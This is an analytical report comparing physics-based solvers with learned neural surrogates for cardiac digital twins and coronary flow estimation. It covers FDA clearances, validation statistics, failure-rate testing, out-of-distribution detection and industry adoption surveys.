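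InEurHeart provides no direct evidence about solvers or learned heart models, but it suggests a better control group for the next trial of simulated hearts. If a scar map alone can shorten a procedure, that trial should compare simulation with a scar map as well as with ordinary mapping. There is a little evidence that the physics adds something. In the mapping study, simulated hearts identified 13 of the 16 critical sites, while a reading of the anatomy alone identified 8. This difference is promising, but it could be due to chance.

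CUVIA-PRR, a randomised trial at four centres in South Korea, tested simulation for a different arrhythmia, persistent atrial fibrillation. All the patients had the standard treatment, which isolates the pulmonary veins electrically. One group also received burns at points where a simulation of the patient's atrium had shown waves rotating. Cardiac Rhythm News' *Digital twin technology helps reduce atrial arrhythmia recurrence after catheter ablation* reports that this group had fewer recurrences.

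This is stronger evidence than TWIN-VT that such a procedure helps, because patients were randomly assigned to receive it. But the comparison group had no extra burns, so the benefit could come more from burning extra tissue than from the simulation's choice of points. A third group with extra burns at points chosen another way would help separate the two explanations.

### Solved and learned blood flow

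Coronary artery products come closest to a natural experiment for comparing solvers with neural networks, because both are used for the same task. Each product uses a CT scan to estimate fractional flow reserve, a pressure ratio with a treatment threshold of 0.80.

HeartFlow came first, and the FDA granted its application on 26 November 2014, after 387 days, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA records. The software traces the arteries in the patient's scan, builds a 3D model of them and computes blood pressure and flow by solving the equations of physics. *Digital twins for cardiac electrophysiology*, a review, lists this among the most established clinical uses of digital twins, supported by numerous clinical studies and randomised trials. The FDA (2025) cleared a newer version, HeartFlow Analysis, in July 2025.

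In 2016, Itu and colleagues trained a network to replace the solver. They used 12,000 synthetic coronary trees and calculated the pressure ratio at points along each one with a simplified flow solver. The network is a learned model in the strict sense, since all its training values came from a solver. The researchers then ran the solver and the network on data from 87 real patients with 125 narrowings. The network's results differed from the solver's by less than 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.004, and the calculation took about 2.4 seconds instead of 196.

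Two years later, the MACHINE registry compared the solver and the network with pressure wire measurements in 525 arteries from 351 patients. Each was right about 78% of the time, compared with 58% for doctors reading the CT images by eye.

These results are old, but they are still some of the best evidence for learned models. The network's estimates differed from the patient's true value, but nearly all of the error came from the solver or the scan. Replacing the solver with the network made almost no difference to the decisions.

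The task suited a network, however, because the solver was simplified and pressure changes fairly smoothly along an artery. A few measurements of width and length describe most narrowings, so synthetic arterial trees can cover the likely range. Simulating an electrical wave that circles a scar in the heart has none of these advantages.

### The network the FDA cleared

On 1 April 2022, the FDA cleared Keya Medical's DeepVessel FFR. According to the company's summary, neural networks first trace the coronary arteries in the scan, and trained analysts correct the tracing where necessary. Two more networks then use the tracing and the scan to estimate the pressure ratio at closely spaced points along each artery. One of them processes the artery as a sequence in both directions, so its estimate at each point can account for narrowings upstream and downstream.

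The networks make their predictions without running a solver for the patient, and the summary does not state whether they were trained on a solver's results or on pressure-wire measurements. At best, then, the networks learned the physics from their training data, and they may not model it at all.

Keya tested the software on 244 patients from eight hospitals, half of them in the US and half in Europe. The table compares the results with those for HeartFlow's second version, which come from a separate Innolitics page. Sensitivity is the share of arteries at or below 0.80 that the software flags, and specificity is the share of the others that it clears.

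| | HeartFlow FFRct 2.0 | DeepVessel FFR 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure ratio | Flow solver | Neural networks |
| Reference standard | Pressure wire | Pressure wire |
| Sensitivity (lower confidence limit) | 84.2% (75.8%) | 86.9% (80.6%) |
| Target for sensitivity | 65% | 75% |
| Specificity (lower confidence limit) | 84.9% (80.4%) | 86.7% (82.0%) |
| Target for specificity | 55% | 70% |
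| Accuracy per patient | 80.0% | 85.2% |

The network met its targets, which were higher than the solver's. This does not show it is more accurate, because the two companies tested different patients, and any product looks better in a study with fewer arteries near 0.80. The differences are also small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

DeepVessel's percentages are based on 311 arteries. Of the 115 that needed flagging, the software flagged 100 and missed 15. Of the other 196, it cleared 170 and wrongly flagged 26. When it flagged an artery, it was right 79% of the time.

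The trial's registration lists 302 patients at 10 hospitals. The summary covers 58 fewer patients and does not explain the difference. Patients can be left out for many innocent reasons, such as a failed pressure measurement. But if the software could not handle the missing patients' scans, its accuracy across all patients seen in a clinic would be lower than the published figure.

The FDA placed the same limits on the use of both products. They are for stable patients with symptoms and coronary artery disease, and a qualified clinician must consider the result together with the patient's history, other tests and professional judgement. In principle, these limits reduce the model's influence. A doctor who doubts the result can also measure the pressure with a wire before placing a stent, while a doctor planning an ablation has no equally simple check.

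### Why clearance needed no proof about equations

The FDA cleared DeepVessel through its 510(k) process, which requires a company to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Keya compared DeepVessel with HeartFlow's product. Keya's summary says that only the algorithms differ and that the differences "do not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness". According to dates in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, the agency agreed that the devices were equivalent 133 days after receiving the application, about a third of the time it had taken with the first HeartFlow product.

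HeartFlow's application created a new category of device, and the rules for that category focus on the software's output. A company must compare the software's results with a clinically accepted measurement, on patients representative of those it is intended for. It must report accuracy across the full range of values and for different patient groups and scanners. It must also show that different operators get consistent results, and state how many scans the software rejects. A neural network can meet all of these requirements as well as a solver can.

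One rule does concern the method, and requires non-clinical tests that demonstrate "the validity of computational modeling methods for flow measurement". Keya's summary describes software testing, two studies of how people use the product, a repeatability test and the clinical study, but no laboratory test of flow. Public summaries are short, so the company may have submitted one. The rule does not require an error bound, and HeartFlow did not need a certified result either.

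The emphasis on clinical accuracy makes sense for this measurement, because errors in the scan can easily outweigh errors in the equations. For smooth, steady flow through a narrow tube, the pressure drop is proportional to 1/r⁴, where r is the radius. Suppose a narrowing takes away 15% of the pressure, so the true ratio is 0.85, and the software traces the radius 10% too small. At the same flow, the calculated drop is

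0.15 × (1/0.9)⁴ ≈ 0.23

The ratio comes out at 0.77, and the patient crosses the treatment threshold. This is only a rough guide, because blood also loses pressure in other ways as it passes through a real narrowing. Even a solver proven to have no numerical error would make this mistake. Comparing the result with pressure-wire measurements would reveal it, along with any mistakes in the network, the assumed blood pressure or the analyst's corrections.

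Coronary flow was a good first application for a learned product because the output that matters is a single number for each artery, and doctors already had an accepted way to measure it. They have no comparable measurement for most of what an ablation planner predicts, because they often cannot find the critical site even with a catheter.

### What clinical accuracy leaves untested

Sensitivity and specificity depend on how many arteries the software puts on the wrong side of 0.80, regardless of how far off each value is. A miss could be an artery at 0.79 that the software put at 0.81, or one at 0.60 that it put at 0.90. Keya's summary does not show how many of the 15 misses were small errors and how many were large, though the FDA's rules require the product's labelling to describe the size of the errors across the range.

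Comparison with the wire also tests only part of the output. DeepVessel maps pressure ratios along every artery, but the study judged success by one verdict for each of the 311 arteries. A network could get that verdict right and still put the pressure drop in the wrong place, and a doctor might rely on the location when deciding where to put a stent. A flow solver is partly protected against this error because its equations link the pressure at each point to the flow and the shape of the artery. Keya describes nothing that would guarantee this link in its networks' output.

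The difference would matter more if someone used the software for a new purpose. To predict the effect of a stent, an engineer can widen the artery in a solver's model and solve the same equations again. The engineer would still need clinical evidence, but would have a physical reason to expect a sensible answer. There is no such reason with a network trained only on untreated arteries, and its accuracy on 244 untreated patients would be little evidence of its accuracy on arteries with stents.

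Keya describes its software as independent of the scanner's manufacturer, meaning that it accepts images from any scanner, but its accuracy could still vary between scanners. The atrial network of Zhou and colleagues lost much of its accuracy when it was used at a hospital that prepared its data differently. Keya's study included several hospitals, which is reassuring, but its summary gives no results for individual scanners. Rare anatomies are a harder problem because a study of this size might include one such patient or none.

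Accuracy also does not guarantee that patients benefit. In a randomised trial in China, doctors who used DeepVessel sent fewer patients for invasive angiograms that led to no treatment. However, more patients received stents or bypasses overall, and the software did not improve symptoms or quality of life or reduce major cardiac events. A solver might well have led to the same outcomes, because they depend heavily on how doctors use the estimate. The trial suggests that agreement with pressure-wire measurements should not be the final goal for either method.

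HeartFlow has all of these gaps too, except the one about physical consistency. However, users of a solver can at least investigate a surprising result by refining the mesh, changing the assumed blood pressure or inspecting the flow.

### What safety reports can reveal

After the FDA clears a device, the manufacturer must still report adverse events related to it. The FDA keeps public databases of these reports and of recalls, but these records are a poor measure of accuracy for software that estimates a number.

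Most wrong answers do not look like malfunctions. In Keya's study, the software missed 13 patients who had a significant narrowing and raised a false alarm in 23 who did not. Among 10,000 similar patients, it would miss about 530 and falsely flag about 940 while performing exactly as its summary describes. The false alarms would lead to extra tests that doctors would regard as routine. Some of the missed patients might have a heart attack months later, and few people would think to blame a scan report from the previous year.

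A lack of adverse event reports is therefore weak evidence that software is accurate. It is better evidence that the software avoids failures people notice at once, such as results attached to the wrong patient or an artery missing from the image. The number of reports also means little unless we know how many patients have used the product, and adverse event databases do not record that. HeartFlow has been on the US market for more than seven years longer than DeepVessel, so it could easily have more reports even if it is safer.

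A report or recall can still be useful, because it may reveal a failure that the clinical study was too small to find. One well-documented case shows that a failure is possible, though not how often it happens. Whether the failure is relevant to learned models depends on its cause. A fault in the web portal that delivers the results would not be evidence about learned models, but a run of errors on scans from one new scanner would point to the weakness that Zhou and colleagues found.

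Companies also change their software, so an old safety record may not apply to a new version. The FDA's entry for DeepVessel shows no authorised change control plan, so Keya would generally have to seek new clearance if it retrained its networks in a way that could significantly affect their accuracy.

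## How much testing a learned model needs before a clinical use

Suppose a company's ablation planner runs a conventional solver, and the company wants to replace the solver with a neural network so that doctors get their targets in seconds. The network, trained on the solver's results, takes the shape of a patient's left ventricle, a map of the scar and the tissue's conductivities, and predicts which sites to burn. The company has to decide how many simulated hearts and how many patients to test the network on. Simulated hearts are easy to produce, so the hard part is working out what the company can learn only by testing on patients.

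### Four places where an error can enter

Information passes from the patient to the model's inputs, from the inputs to the equations, from the equations to the solver, and from the solver to the network. The earlier limit on the error in an arrival time T treated the gap between the equation and the patient as one term. Separating faulty inputs from faulty equations gives:

|T_network − T_patient| ≤ |T_network − T_solver| + |T_solver − T_exact| + |T_exact − T_ideal| + |T_ideal − T_patient|

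T_exact is the exact solution for the inputs estimated from the scan, and T_ideal is the exact solution for the patient's true inputs.

| Link | Example of an error | Test | Source of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient to inputs | The scan blurs a strip of living muscle inside the scar | Several operators process the same scan, and the modeller varies the inputs | Patients' scans |
| Inputs to equations | Real tissue behaves in a way the equations leave out | Comparison with catheter recordings | Patients |
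| Equations to solver | The mesh is too coarse for the border zone | Finer meshes and shorter time steps on many hearts | Solver runs |
| Solver to network | The network smooths over a narrow conducting channel | Comparison with the solver on new hearts | Solver runs |

The FDA's example workflow for patient-specific models includes tests for the first three links. The developer splits each patient's data in two, builds the model from one part and checks its predictions against the other.

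The network adds only the last link, but it can also weaken the first. Zhou and colleagues' atrial network, for example, has no input for fibrosis, so it cannot use what even a good scan shows about it. Other inputs are available only during development. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) notes that simulations supply every input a network needs for training, but in operation some may be estimated, late or missing. Conductivity is one example. *CoMetaPNS* (2026), a study of learned heart models, notes that a patient's own parameters are often unknown, so even an accurate network may not be personalised to that patient.

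Comparing the network's targets with catheter recordings has the advantage of testing all four links at once, but two errors can cancel out. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) calls this getting the "right answer for the wrong reason". The model may then fail on the next patient, for whom the errors do not cancel. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* (Aycock, Battisti and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes testing each part of a simulation alone before testing the whole.

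### Three divided by the number of cases

Count it as a failure if no predicted target is within 5 millimetres of the site that keeps the tachycardia going, the margin Waight and colleagues used. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

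So 300 cases without a failure support a rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. Any failures raise the number of cases needed:

| Failures seen | Cases needed to support 1% | Cases needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

A good model can easily fail the strictest version of this test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 cases without a failure. A sensible company would plan a larger test that allows a few failures.

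The right limit on the failure rate depends on how often a failure would hurt someone. Aycock and colleagues give an example scale in which harm is "occasional" between 0.1% and 1%, "remote" between 0.01% and 0.1%, and "improbable" below 0.01%. Showing directly that harm is improbable would take 30,000 patients with no cases of harm. But a wrong target does not always cause harm. If doctors also map the heart and catch nine out of ten wrong targets, a 1% failure rate would harm at most 0.1% of patients. The company would then need evidence that doctors catch that many.

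Few patients are available for testing. TWIN-VT treated only ten, and Waight and colleagues confirmed 16 critical sites in 18 patients. The solver-based models missed three of those sites. A planner that misses about a fifth of the sites would fail a test for a 1% miss rate. Even measuring its miss rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 235 confirmed sites, or roughly 260 patients.

To check how closely the network matches the solver, the company can test it on 3,000 new simulated hearts. Pacing each heart from nine sites requires 27,000 simulations. At one minute each, as in Zhou and colleagues' atrial runs, they would take about 19 days on one graphics processor. Simulating a tachycardia takes longer than a single activation, but the test is still feasible.

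A company can combine the two kinds of test. If the solver-based planner fails in 20% of patients, and the network chooses different targets from the solver in 0.1%, then the network-based planner fails in at most 20.1%. A company that has already validated its solver on patients doesn't have to start again. This is a considerable advantage of training a network on a solver rather than directly on patient outcomes.

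However, the 0.1% limit applies to real patients only if the simulated hearts resemble theirs. The cases must also be independent. Nine pacing sites in one heart count as one case, and 3,000 hearts made by altering 30 scans could provide as few as 30 independent cases, which would support a limit of 10% rather than 0.1%.

Viceconti, Lanubile and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Credibility Assessment of In Silico Medicine Predictors to Machine Learning Predictors*, give a worked example of testing this last link. They trained a learned model to imitate a physics model that calculates the strain in a patient's thigh bone during a fall. On the 20% of the data kept for testing, the root-mean-square error was 194 microstrain (millionths of the original length). The largest error was 1,282, just under the limit of 1,300 that they had set with the physics model's clinical accuracy in mind. The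 model passed, but more test cases could raise the largest error and could not lower it.

### Cases that random testing rarely finds

If 2% of patients have very large scars, a study of 300 patients will include about six of them. Even if the model fails on none of the six, its failure rate in that group could still be 39%. A random sample would need about 15,000 patients to include 300 with very large scars, so the company would have to recruit them specifically.

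Networks often work worst for the patients most likely to need a simulation. *Synthetic Dataset Generation, Physical Consistency and Active Learning for Shape-Informed Surrogate Modeling* (Romor, Schussnig and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to predict blood flow in the aorta and tested them on 100 synthetic shapes. The mean pressure error was about 2%, but the largest was about 100%. The largest velocity errors, up to 20%, occurred where the descending aorta narrowed. The training shapes represented healthy aortas, but doctors are more likely to order simulations for narrowed ones.

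The thigh-bone model shows a similar pattern. Its errors in the main tensile strain were correlated with the strain itself (a coefficient of 0.57), so accuracy depended on how heavily the bone was loaded. The learned model probably pulled extreme values towards the average, as fitted models often do. Viceconti and colleagues instead blame the physics model's assumption that bone is linearly elastic, which becomes less true at high strain. But the training data and the reference values both came from that physics model, so the assumption is unlikely to explain the errors.

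Landslide engineers have measured how overlooking rare cases can change an estimated failure probability. In *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator*, Robjanghvad and Youwai (2026) simulated a 3-metre slope whose soil strength varied from place to place. The slope collapses if its factor of safety, the ratio of the soil's strength to the strength needed to hold the slope up, is below 1. They ran 1,000 random soil patterns through a physics-informed solver, and the slope collapsed in only one.

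A simple learned model fitted to these 1,000 results gave a collapse probability of 1.6 × 10⁻³. Refitting it with 300 added patterns chosen to be close to collapse, of which 128 did collapse, lowered the estimate to 6.7 × 10⁻⁴, less than half the earlier figure.

The 300 patterns also provided a reference value through importance sampling. This method draws dangerous cases more often than they naturally occur and gives each one less weight to compensate, so a pattern drawn 100 times as often counts as one hundredth of a case. The reference value was 9.1 × 10⁻⁴, with a 95% interval from 6.5 to 12.0 × 10⁻⁴. The refitted model's estimate fell inside this interval, but the original model's did not.

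The original model erred on the safe side only by luck. A traditional method for analysing slopes gave a probability of collapse 8.3 times lower than the reference, although its factors of safety were only about 3% too high. Collapse is roughly three standard deviations from the average slope, where a small shift changes the probability a lot. Robjanghvad and Youwai calculate that a systematic error of 2% in the factor of safety would roughly double or halve the probability.

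The ablation company could also choose scars that only just sustain a circuit, run the solver on them, and use some for training and others for testing. This would improve the network where it matters most. Turning the results into a failure rate for patients would be harder, because nobody knows how common each shape of scar is. The slope researchers knew how common each soil pattern was because they had defined the distribution themselves.

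Searching for the best burn also makes its benefit look larger than it is. Suppose the network compares 1,000 equally good burns, and its estimates of the recurrence risk have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The burn that looks best will look about 6.5 points better than it is, because the search selects the burn whose risk is most underestimated. A test on randomly chosen burns would not reveal this, so the company should test the burns that the software recommends. *SOFA* (2025), a learned model that adjusts ablation settings for atrial fibrillation, reduced the predicted recurrence risk by 22.18%, but the prediction came from the model itself, so some of the improvement could come from the same effect.

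### What the published frameworks leave out

Several FDA researchers helped write the two 2024 frameworks, but the advice in them is not FDA policy. Both frameworks are for in silico trials, but their way of dividing a simulation into parts also applies to treatment planning.

Pathmanathan and colleagues recommend comparing an emulator, their term for a fast learned substitute, with the full patient model. They do not assign this comparison to any of the FDA's eight categories of evidence, and their workflow assumes that there is no emulator. They acknowledge that the methods for assessing physics-based and data-driven models "are not harmonized", which makes combinations of the two difficult to assess. Aycock and colleagues also mention learned substitutes, but put the assessment of data-driven models outside their scope.

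The FDA wrote its workflow for software that solves differential equations for each patient. A company could follow it for the original planner, but it has no step for the network. The agency also considers checks on the simulations that inform real decisions irrelevant before approval, because doctors run those simulations only once the software is on the market. A solver's developer can at least test beforehand that the mesh suits a range of patients, whereas any check of a network on a new patient has to be part of the software.

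For machine learning models, Viceconti and colleagues suggest changing each input by 1% and checking that the output changes only slightly. An ablation planner might fail this test for a good reason, since a tiny change in a scar can decide whether a circuit forms. It would be fairer to check whether the network's answer flips for the same hearts as the solver's.

Viceconti and colleagues mainly argue that a physics-based model uses inputs known to be sufficient, while a machine-learning model might depend on something nobody measured, so it is credible only under the conditions in which someone has tested it. This objection is weaker for a network trained on a solver's output. The solver's inputs completely determine that output, so a network that receives all of them isn't missing anything the solver uses. The solver and the network can still both miss something that matters in the patient,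 and Viceconti and colleagues concede that physics-based models of the body often leave out a good deal of biology.

### Recognising an unfamiliar patient

*Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026) warns that networks can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs even when their ordinary test scores are excellent. The planner therefore needs to recognise patients outside its training range and pass them to the solver.

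The simplest check is to reject impossible inputs, but this does not help with real patients who are merely unusual. The blood-flow model in *Real-Time Surrogate Modeling for Personalized Blood Flow Prediction and Hemodynamic Analysis* (2026) uses this check, and its results were still worse on a large clinical dataset than on another dataset.

*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler, 2025) trains a second network to estimate, based on the training data, how likely an input and its prediction are to occur together. It calculates this score for a few dozen familiar cases and flags any new case whose score is more than 1.5 standard deviations below their median score. Low scores coincided with large errors in tests that included simulated waves, fluid flow and brain tumour scans.

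This score can flag an accurate prediction, which only wastes time. If the scores follow a bell curve, the solver would run unnecessarily for about 7 in 100 ordinary patients. The score can also accept a bad prediction, which is dangerous, and Raonić and colleagues stress that the link between score and error is heuristic. Mathematicians have proved bounds on the error of each prediction for simpler problems. Such bounds would be safer, but nobody has a useful one for a heartbeat.

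Another option is to check the residual, which measures how far a prediction is from satisfying the governing equations. Romor and colleagues found that it was largest for the aortas with the largest errors. But a planner that outputs only targets would not provide enough information to calculate the residual, and *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (2026) notes the same problem for a network that predicts only a surface quantity.

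The company also has to test the detector. Suppose the network is wrong in 2% of cases and the detector catches 90% of those errors, so that 0.2% of cases contain an undetected error. To support the 90% figure, the detector would have to catch all of 29 known errors. At an error rate of 2%, finding 29 errors takes about 1,450 test hearts, which the solver can supply.

Falling back on the solver is practical for ablation because the scan normally happens before the procedure, so a few hours' delay for some patients is acceptable. The solver would not help if the scan was poor, since it would use the same faulty inputs. A patient who is unusual for the network may also be unlike any patient the company used to validate the solver. In both cases the safest output is no target, and the doctor would map the heart in the usual way.

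### Testing again after retraining

A retrained network is a new model, so the old count of cases without a failure no longer applies. Suppose the first version fails on two of 300 test hearts, and the company adds those two to the training data. If the new version then passes all 300, this does not support a failure rate below 1%, because the network has been trained on the cases it got wrong. To support that rate, the new version would have to pass on 300 new hearts.

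The company can easily get new cases to test the link between solver and network. Patient recordings are too scarce to use only once, so the company could keep one set from the developers, run each new version on it and tell them only whether the version passed. After many versions, though, one may pass by chance. The company could also count how many patients would get different targets from the old and new versions, and ask doctors to review only those patients.

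A network can also become less accurate without being changed, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Tests against the solver would not detect this, because the solver receives the same altered inputs. Viceconti and colleagues recommend making approval conditional on periodic retesting, with data from widely different settings. For the ablation planner, this means testing on more mapped patients every few years, and a company should include that cost when it compares a network with a solver. A solver-based planner also depends on the scanner, so it should have some retesting too.

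### What the speed makes possible

The strongest argument for the network is still that it is fast enough to make uncertainty quantification practical. The FDA's workflow lets developers skip this step if they can justify doing so because they have too little data or the computation would be too demanding. Aycock and colleagues call it "extremely computationally expensive" to do for every virtual patient in a trial. A doctor may therefore get a single target from a solver without knowing whether a slightly different scar boundary would have moved it.

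Suppose the planner tries 1,000 plausible versions of a patient's scar and conductivities, each paced from nine sites. A solver that takes 19 minutes per simulation would need 119 days, while a network that takes 10 milliseconds would need 90 seconds. The doctor could then see that one site is critical in 80% of the versions and another in only 40%, with a sampling error of about 3 percentage points. With 20 versions, which is closer to what is practical with a solver, the sampling error could be as large as 22 points, and the two sites might be hard to tell apart.

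The network's own errors could distort these percentages, and its uncertainty estimates are not a reliable safeguard. According to *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* (2026), the uncertainty estimates built into learned models are not necessarily well calibrated.

A few solver runs can correct much of the distortion. The modeller runs the network on all the versions, runs the solver on a random few, and adds the average difference:

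solver average ≈ network average over 10,000 versions + average of (solver − network) over 20 versions

Suppose the arrival time varies between versions with a standard deviation of 12 milliseconds, and the difference between solver and network has a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds. Twenty solver runs alone would give the average with a standard error of 2.7 milliseconds. Using the network as well reduces it to 0.7 milliseconds, which would otherwise take about 320 solver runs. If the network is consistently 5 milliseconds late, the correction removes this delay. At 19 minutes per run, 20 solver runs take just over six hours, while 320 would take about four days.

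The same method works for estimating the probability that a site is critical, although it helps less if the network and the solver often disagree. It corrects averages over many versions of a patient's heart, not the prediction for any one version, so the company could reserve a few solver runs for the burn the planner finally recommends.

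## What surveys and company practice show about slow adoption

A company may still decide not to use a network that passes all its tests. Surveys suggest that most large engineering companies have tried learned models but few rely on them. There is less evidence on medical device companies, and most of it concerns simulation in general rather than learned models.

### Many pilots, little routine use

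In April 2023, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed members of NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, and received 176 responses. According to McKinsey's *Unveiling the next frontier of engineering simulation*, 99% of respondents worked at organisations that used conventional methods such as finite elements, and more than half applied them at scale. Only 5% said their organisation had fully integrated AI-based methods into product development, though just over 60% of the others were running pilots or proofs of concept.

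SimScale's *The State of Engineering AI 2026* (2026) gives more recent figures. For the report, a research firm surveyed 350 senior engineering leaders at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Of these, 92% said they had used surrogate models in 2025 to speed up simulation or explore designs, but only 8% had deployed them extensively. SimScale sells simulation software with AI features, so it has an interest in the results.

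SimScale had asked 300 people similar questions in May 2025 for its *State of Engineering AI 2025* (2025). Between the two surveys, the share running AI pilots in engineering rose from 42% to 80%, while the share with a mature programme went from 7% (21 respondents) to 9% (about 32). The difference between those last two percentages could easily be due to chance.

Adoption is therefore slow specifically in the move from pilot to routine use. Some of this delay is ordinary. SimScale found that companies took eight months on average to go from starting a pilot to production, so many pilots that began in late 2025 could not have reached production by the second survey, in February 2026.

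### Simulation in medicine

The Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC) is a partnership between device companies and US agencies including the FDA. It has surveyed manufacturers twice, nearly a decade apart, with about 40 taking part each time. MDIC published a report on the second survey, which dates from 2021. *Resources*, an FDA scientist's personal reading list, gives the report's date as 2023. MDIC concluded that simulation was well established in the industry and growing rapidly, but that the industry was still behind aviation and car making in using it.

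MedTech Intelligence's *Medical Device Computational Modeling and Simulation Reports Highlights Best Uses and Barriers* reports that 72% of survey respondents had simulation resources in-house and 69% strongly agreed that simulation could bring their product to market sooner. The most common barrier was uncertainty about what regulators expect (61%), followed by a lack of expertise (49%) and a poorly defined business case (39%). MathWorks' *How In Silico Medicine Can Accelerate Innovation in Medical Devices* lists two more barriers from the same survey, expense and scientific maturity, at 32% each.

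These percentages are imprecise. If each of 40 manufacturers gave one answer, 61% is about 24 of them and 49% is about 20, and the 95% confidence interval for the 61% runs from roughly 46% to 76%, so unclear expectations may not be the leading barrier.

The doubts about scientific maturity have some basis. *A systematic review of cardiac in-silico clinical trials* found that 81% of the studies it covered had no sensitivity analysis, which checks how much the results depend on the inputs. About 75% reported some validation, but its quality varied.

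KPMG surveyed and interviewed people who work with simulated evidence for a University of Manchester report, *In Silico Regulatory Evidence Utilisation within the Life Science Sector* (2024). It reports that device companies have used simulation for more than 15 years, and that drug companies use it less in their submissions. Its use in drug submissions is growing, however. Drug Discovery News' *How modeling and simulation are reshaping regulatory science* quotes an executive at the simulation company Certara as saying that the FDA was sent more than twice as many quantitative systems pharmacology models, which represent how a drug acts on the body's biology, after 2021.

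Doctors seem willing to use simulations but rarely do. *Mapping the use of computational modelling and simulation in clinics* (Lesage, Van Oudheusden et al., 2023) reports on 163 clinicians surveyed between November 2020 and March 2021. On average they rated their trust in simulation at 6.6 out of 10, and 55% had used it to plan a procedure. About half of that 55% had used it fewer than five times in the past year. The survey counted both physics-based and data-driven methods. It recruited partly through an institute that promotes simulation in medicine, so clinicians in general probably use it less.

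### What companies have documented

In most published examples, companies use simulation early in development or alongside physical tests. KPMG reports that orthopaedic companies have long used it to find the worst-case version of an implant, which they then test physically. MathWorks describes how Cambridge Consultants used simulation to help design a ventilator in 47 days, and how Tandem Diabetes Care used virtual patients in developing continuous glucose monitoring.

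Medtronic went further. According to KPMG, it used digital twins instead of a traditional clinical trial to answer an FDA question about an implantable device, saving two years and €10 million. None of these accounts mentions a learned model that replaced a solver.

Companies may use learned models to explore designs and solvers to support their submissions, but the evidence is indirect. In SimScale's 2026 survey, 71% of respondents said a person had to review every AI output. At formal pass/fail design reviews, 13% did not let AI make the decision, and 79% allowed it only with further checks. Rescale's *NAFEMS Americas 2026* (2026), a software company's account of an engineering conference, describes high interest in learned physics models and demanding standards for validating them. When MDIC (2024) and the FDA held a symposium on simulation in medical devices, the published session descriptions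 covered credibility, quality systems and clinical use, but did not mention machine learning.

This evidence fits the guess, but none of these sources documents a device that was designed with a learned model and then submitted with results from a solver. Keya Medical's neural networks are an exception, but Keya had pressure-wire measurements to test them against. A company that simulates fatigue in an implant over 20 years of use has no such measurements, and may feel safer with a solver.

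### Do the stated reasons hold up?

Surveys report different obstacles to adoption, partly because their questions and respondents differ. Rescale's *The Future of Simulation-Driven Product Development* (2025) adds a fourth set of answers.

| | MDIC | McKinsey | Rescale | SimScale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Simulation in general | AI-based simulation | AI methods for simulation | Scaling AI in engineering |
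| Date of survey | 2021 | April 2023 | 2025 | February 2026 |
| Sample | About 40 device manufacturers | 176 people | More than 165 people | 350 people |
| Life sciences | All | Included | 3% | 17% |
| Main barriers | Unclear regulatory expectations 61%, expertise 49% | Skills and limited understanding of the benefits, 61% | Skills 47%, trust and accuracy 41% | Data 74%, governance and compliance 48% |

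**Unclear rules and missing standards.** Regulation does not seem to be the main obstacle, because companies have also been slow to adopt learned models where no regulator examines the simulation. The 5% in McKinsey's survey covers many industries and includes internal design work. Car companies were the most likely to have at least experimented with AI-based simulation, at 76%, but the heavily regulated aerospace and defence sector came second, at 69%.

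Rules probably matter more once a company wants to use a simulation as evidence. The 61% in MDIC's survey predates the FDA's 2023 guidance, so the figure for solvers may since have fallen. There is less reason to expect this for learned models, because the guidance does not cover them. In 2026, ASME published VVUQ 40.1, a worked example of its device standard. It makes the solver route easier to follow and may widen the gap between solvers and learned models. In the UK, the Academy of Medical Sciences (2025) was still asking for clear expectations on how to validate AI and computational models in clinical trials.

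Some companies may also not need simulated evidence. KPMG points out that about 80% of devices in the US are in the two lower-risk classes, where a manufacturer can often rely on evidence from a similar device already on the market.

In McKinsey's survey, users who did not list accuracy as a concern when choosing tools were more than twice as likely to have put AI-based simulation into operation. McKinsey takes this as a sign that these users understand the tools' limits and work around them. But they might equally have chosen tasks where accuracy matters less, or failed to look for errors.

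Experience with simulation does not necessarily remove doubts about it. People who already used AI-based simulation were more likely than others to say that persuading colleagues to trust it was an obstacle. In a survey of clinicians by Lesage and colleagues, those who had used simulation were less inclined to call it accurate enough than those who had never used it. Both results suggest that caution comes partly from seeing the tools at work, although the clinicians were judging all kinds of simulation, not just AI-based ones.

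**Data.** SimScale's 74% and Rescale's 21% for "data and compute limitations" are hard to reconcile. SimScale asked about all uses of AI in engineering, and its respondents may have been thinking of scattered company records. Rescale found that 56% of its respondents kept simulation data in local files, so many companies probably have training data they can't easily use.

For heart models, a shortage of varied anatomies is a more plausible obstacle than a shortage of simulation results, because a company that has a solver can generate more simulations but not more patients. Even Zhou and colleagues had only 147 atria.

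A lack of skills comes up in every survey as a reason for slow adoption, and the MDIC figures give this some support. If the same respondents answered both questions, at least 21% of them had simulation resources in-house and still cited a lack of expertise. Learned models require a second kind of expertise, because someone has to understand both the network and the solver that generated its training data. However, a company can hire staff or consultants if the benefit is large enough, so a persistent shortage of skills may also mean that managers do not expect much benefit.

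**Existing solvers.** Companies have reason to keep using a solver when their validation records and trained staff make the next project cheaper, but the money already spent on it is not in itself a reason. Companies that switch to a learned model usually keep the solver anyway, because they still need it to produce training data and check unusual cases. Only 19% of SimScale's survey respondents said old desktop simulation tools slowed them down, while 42% cited difficulty in making software work together.

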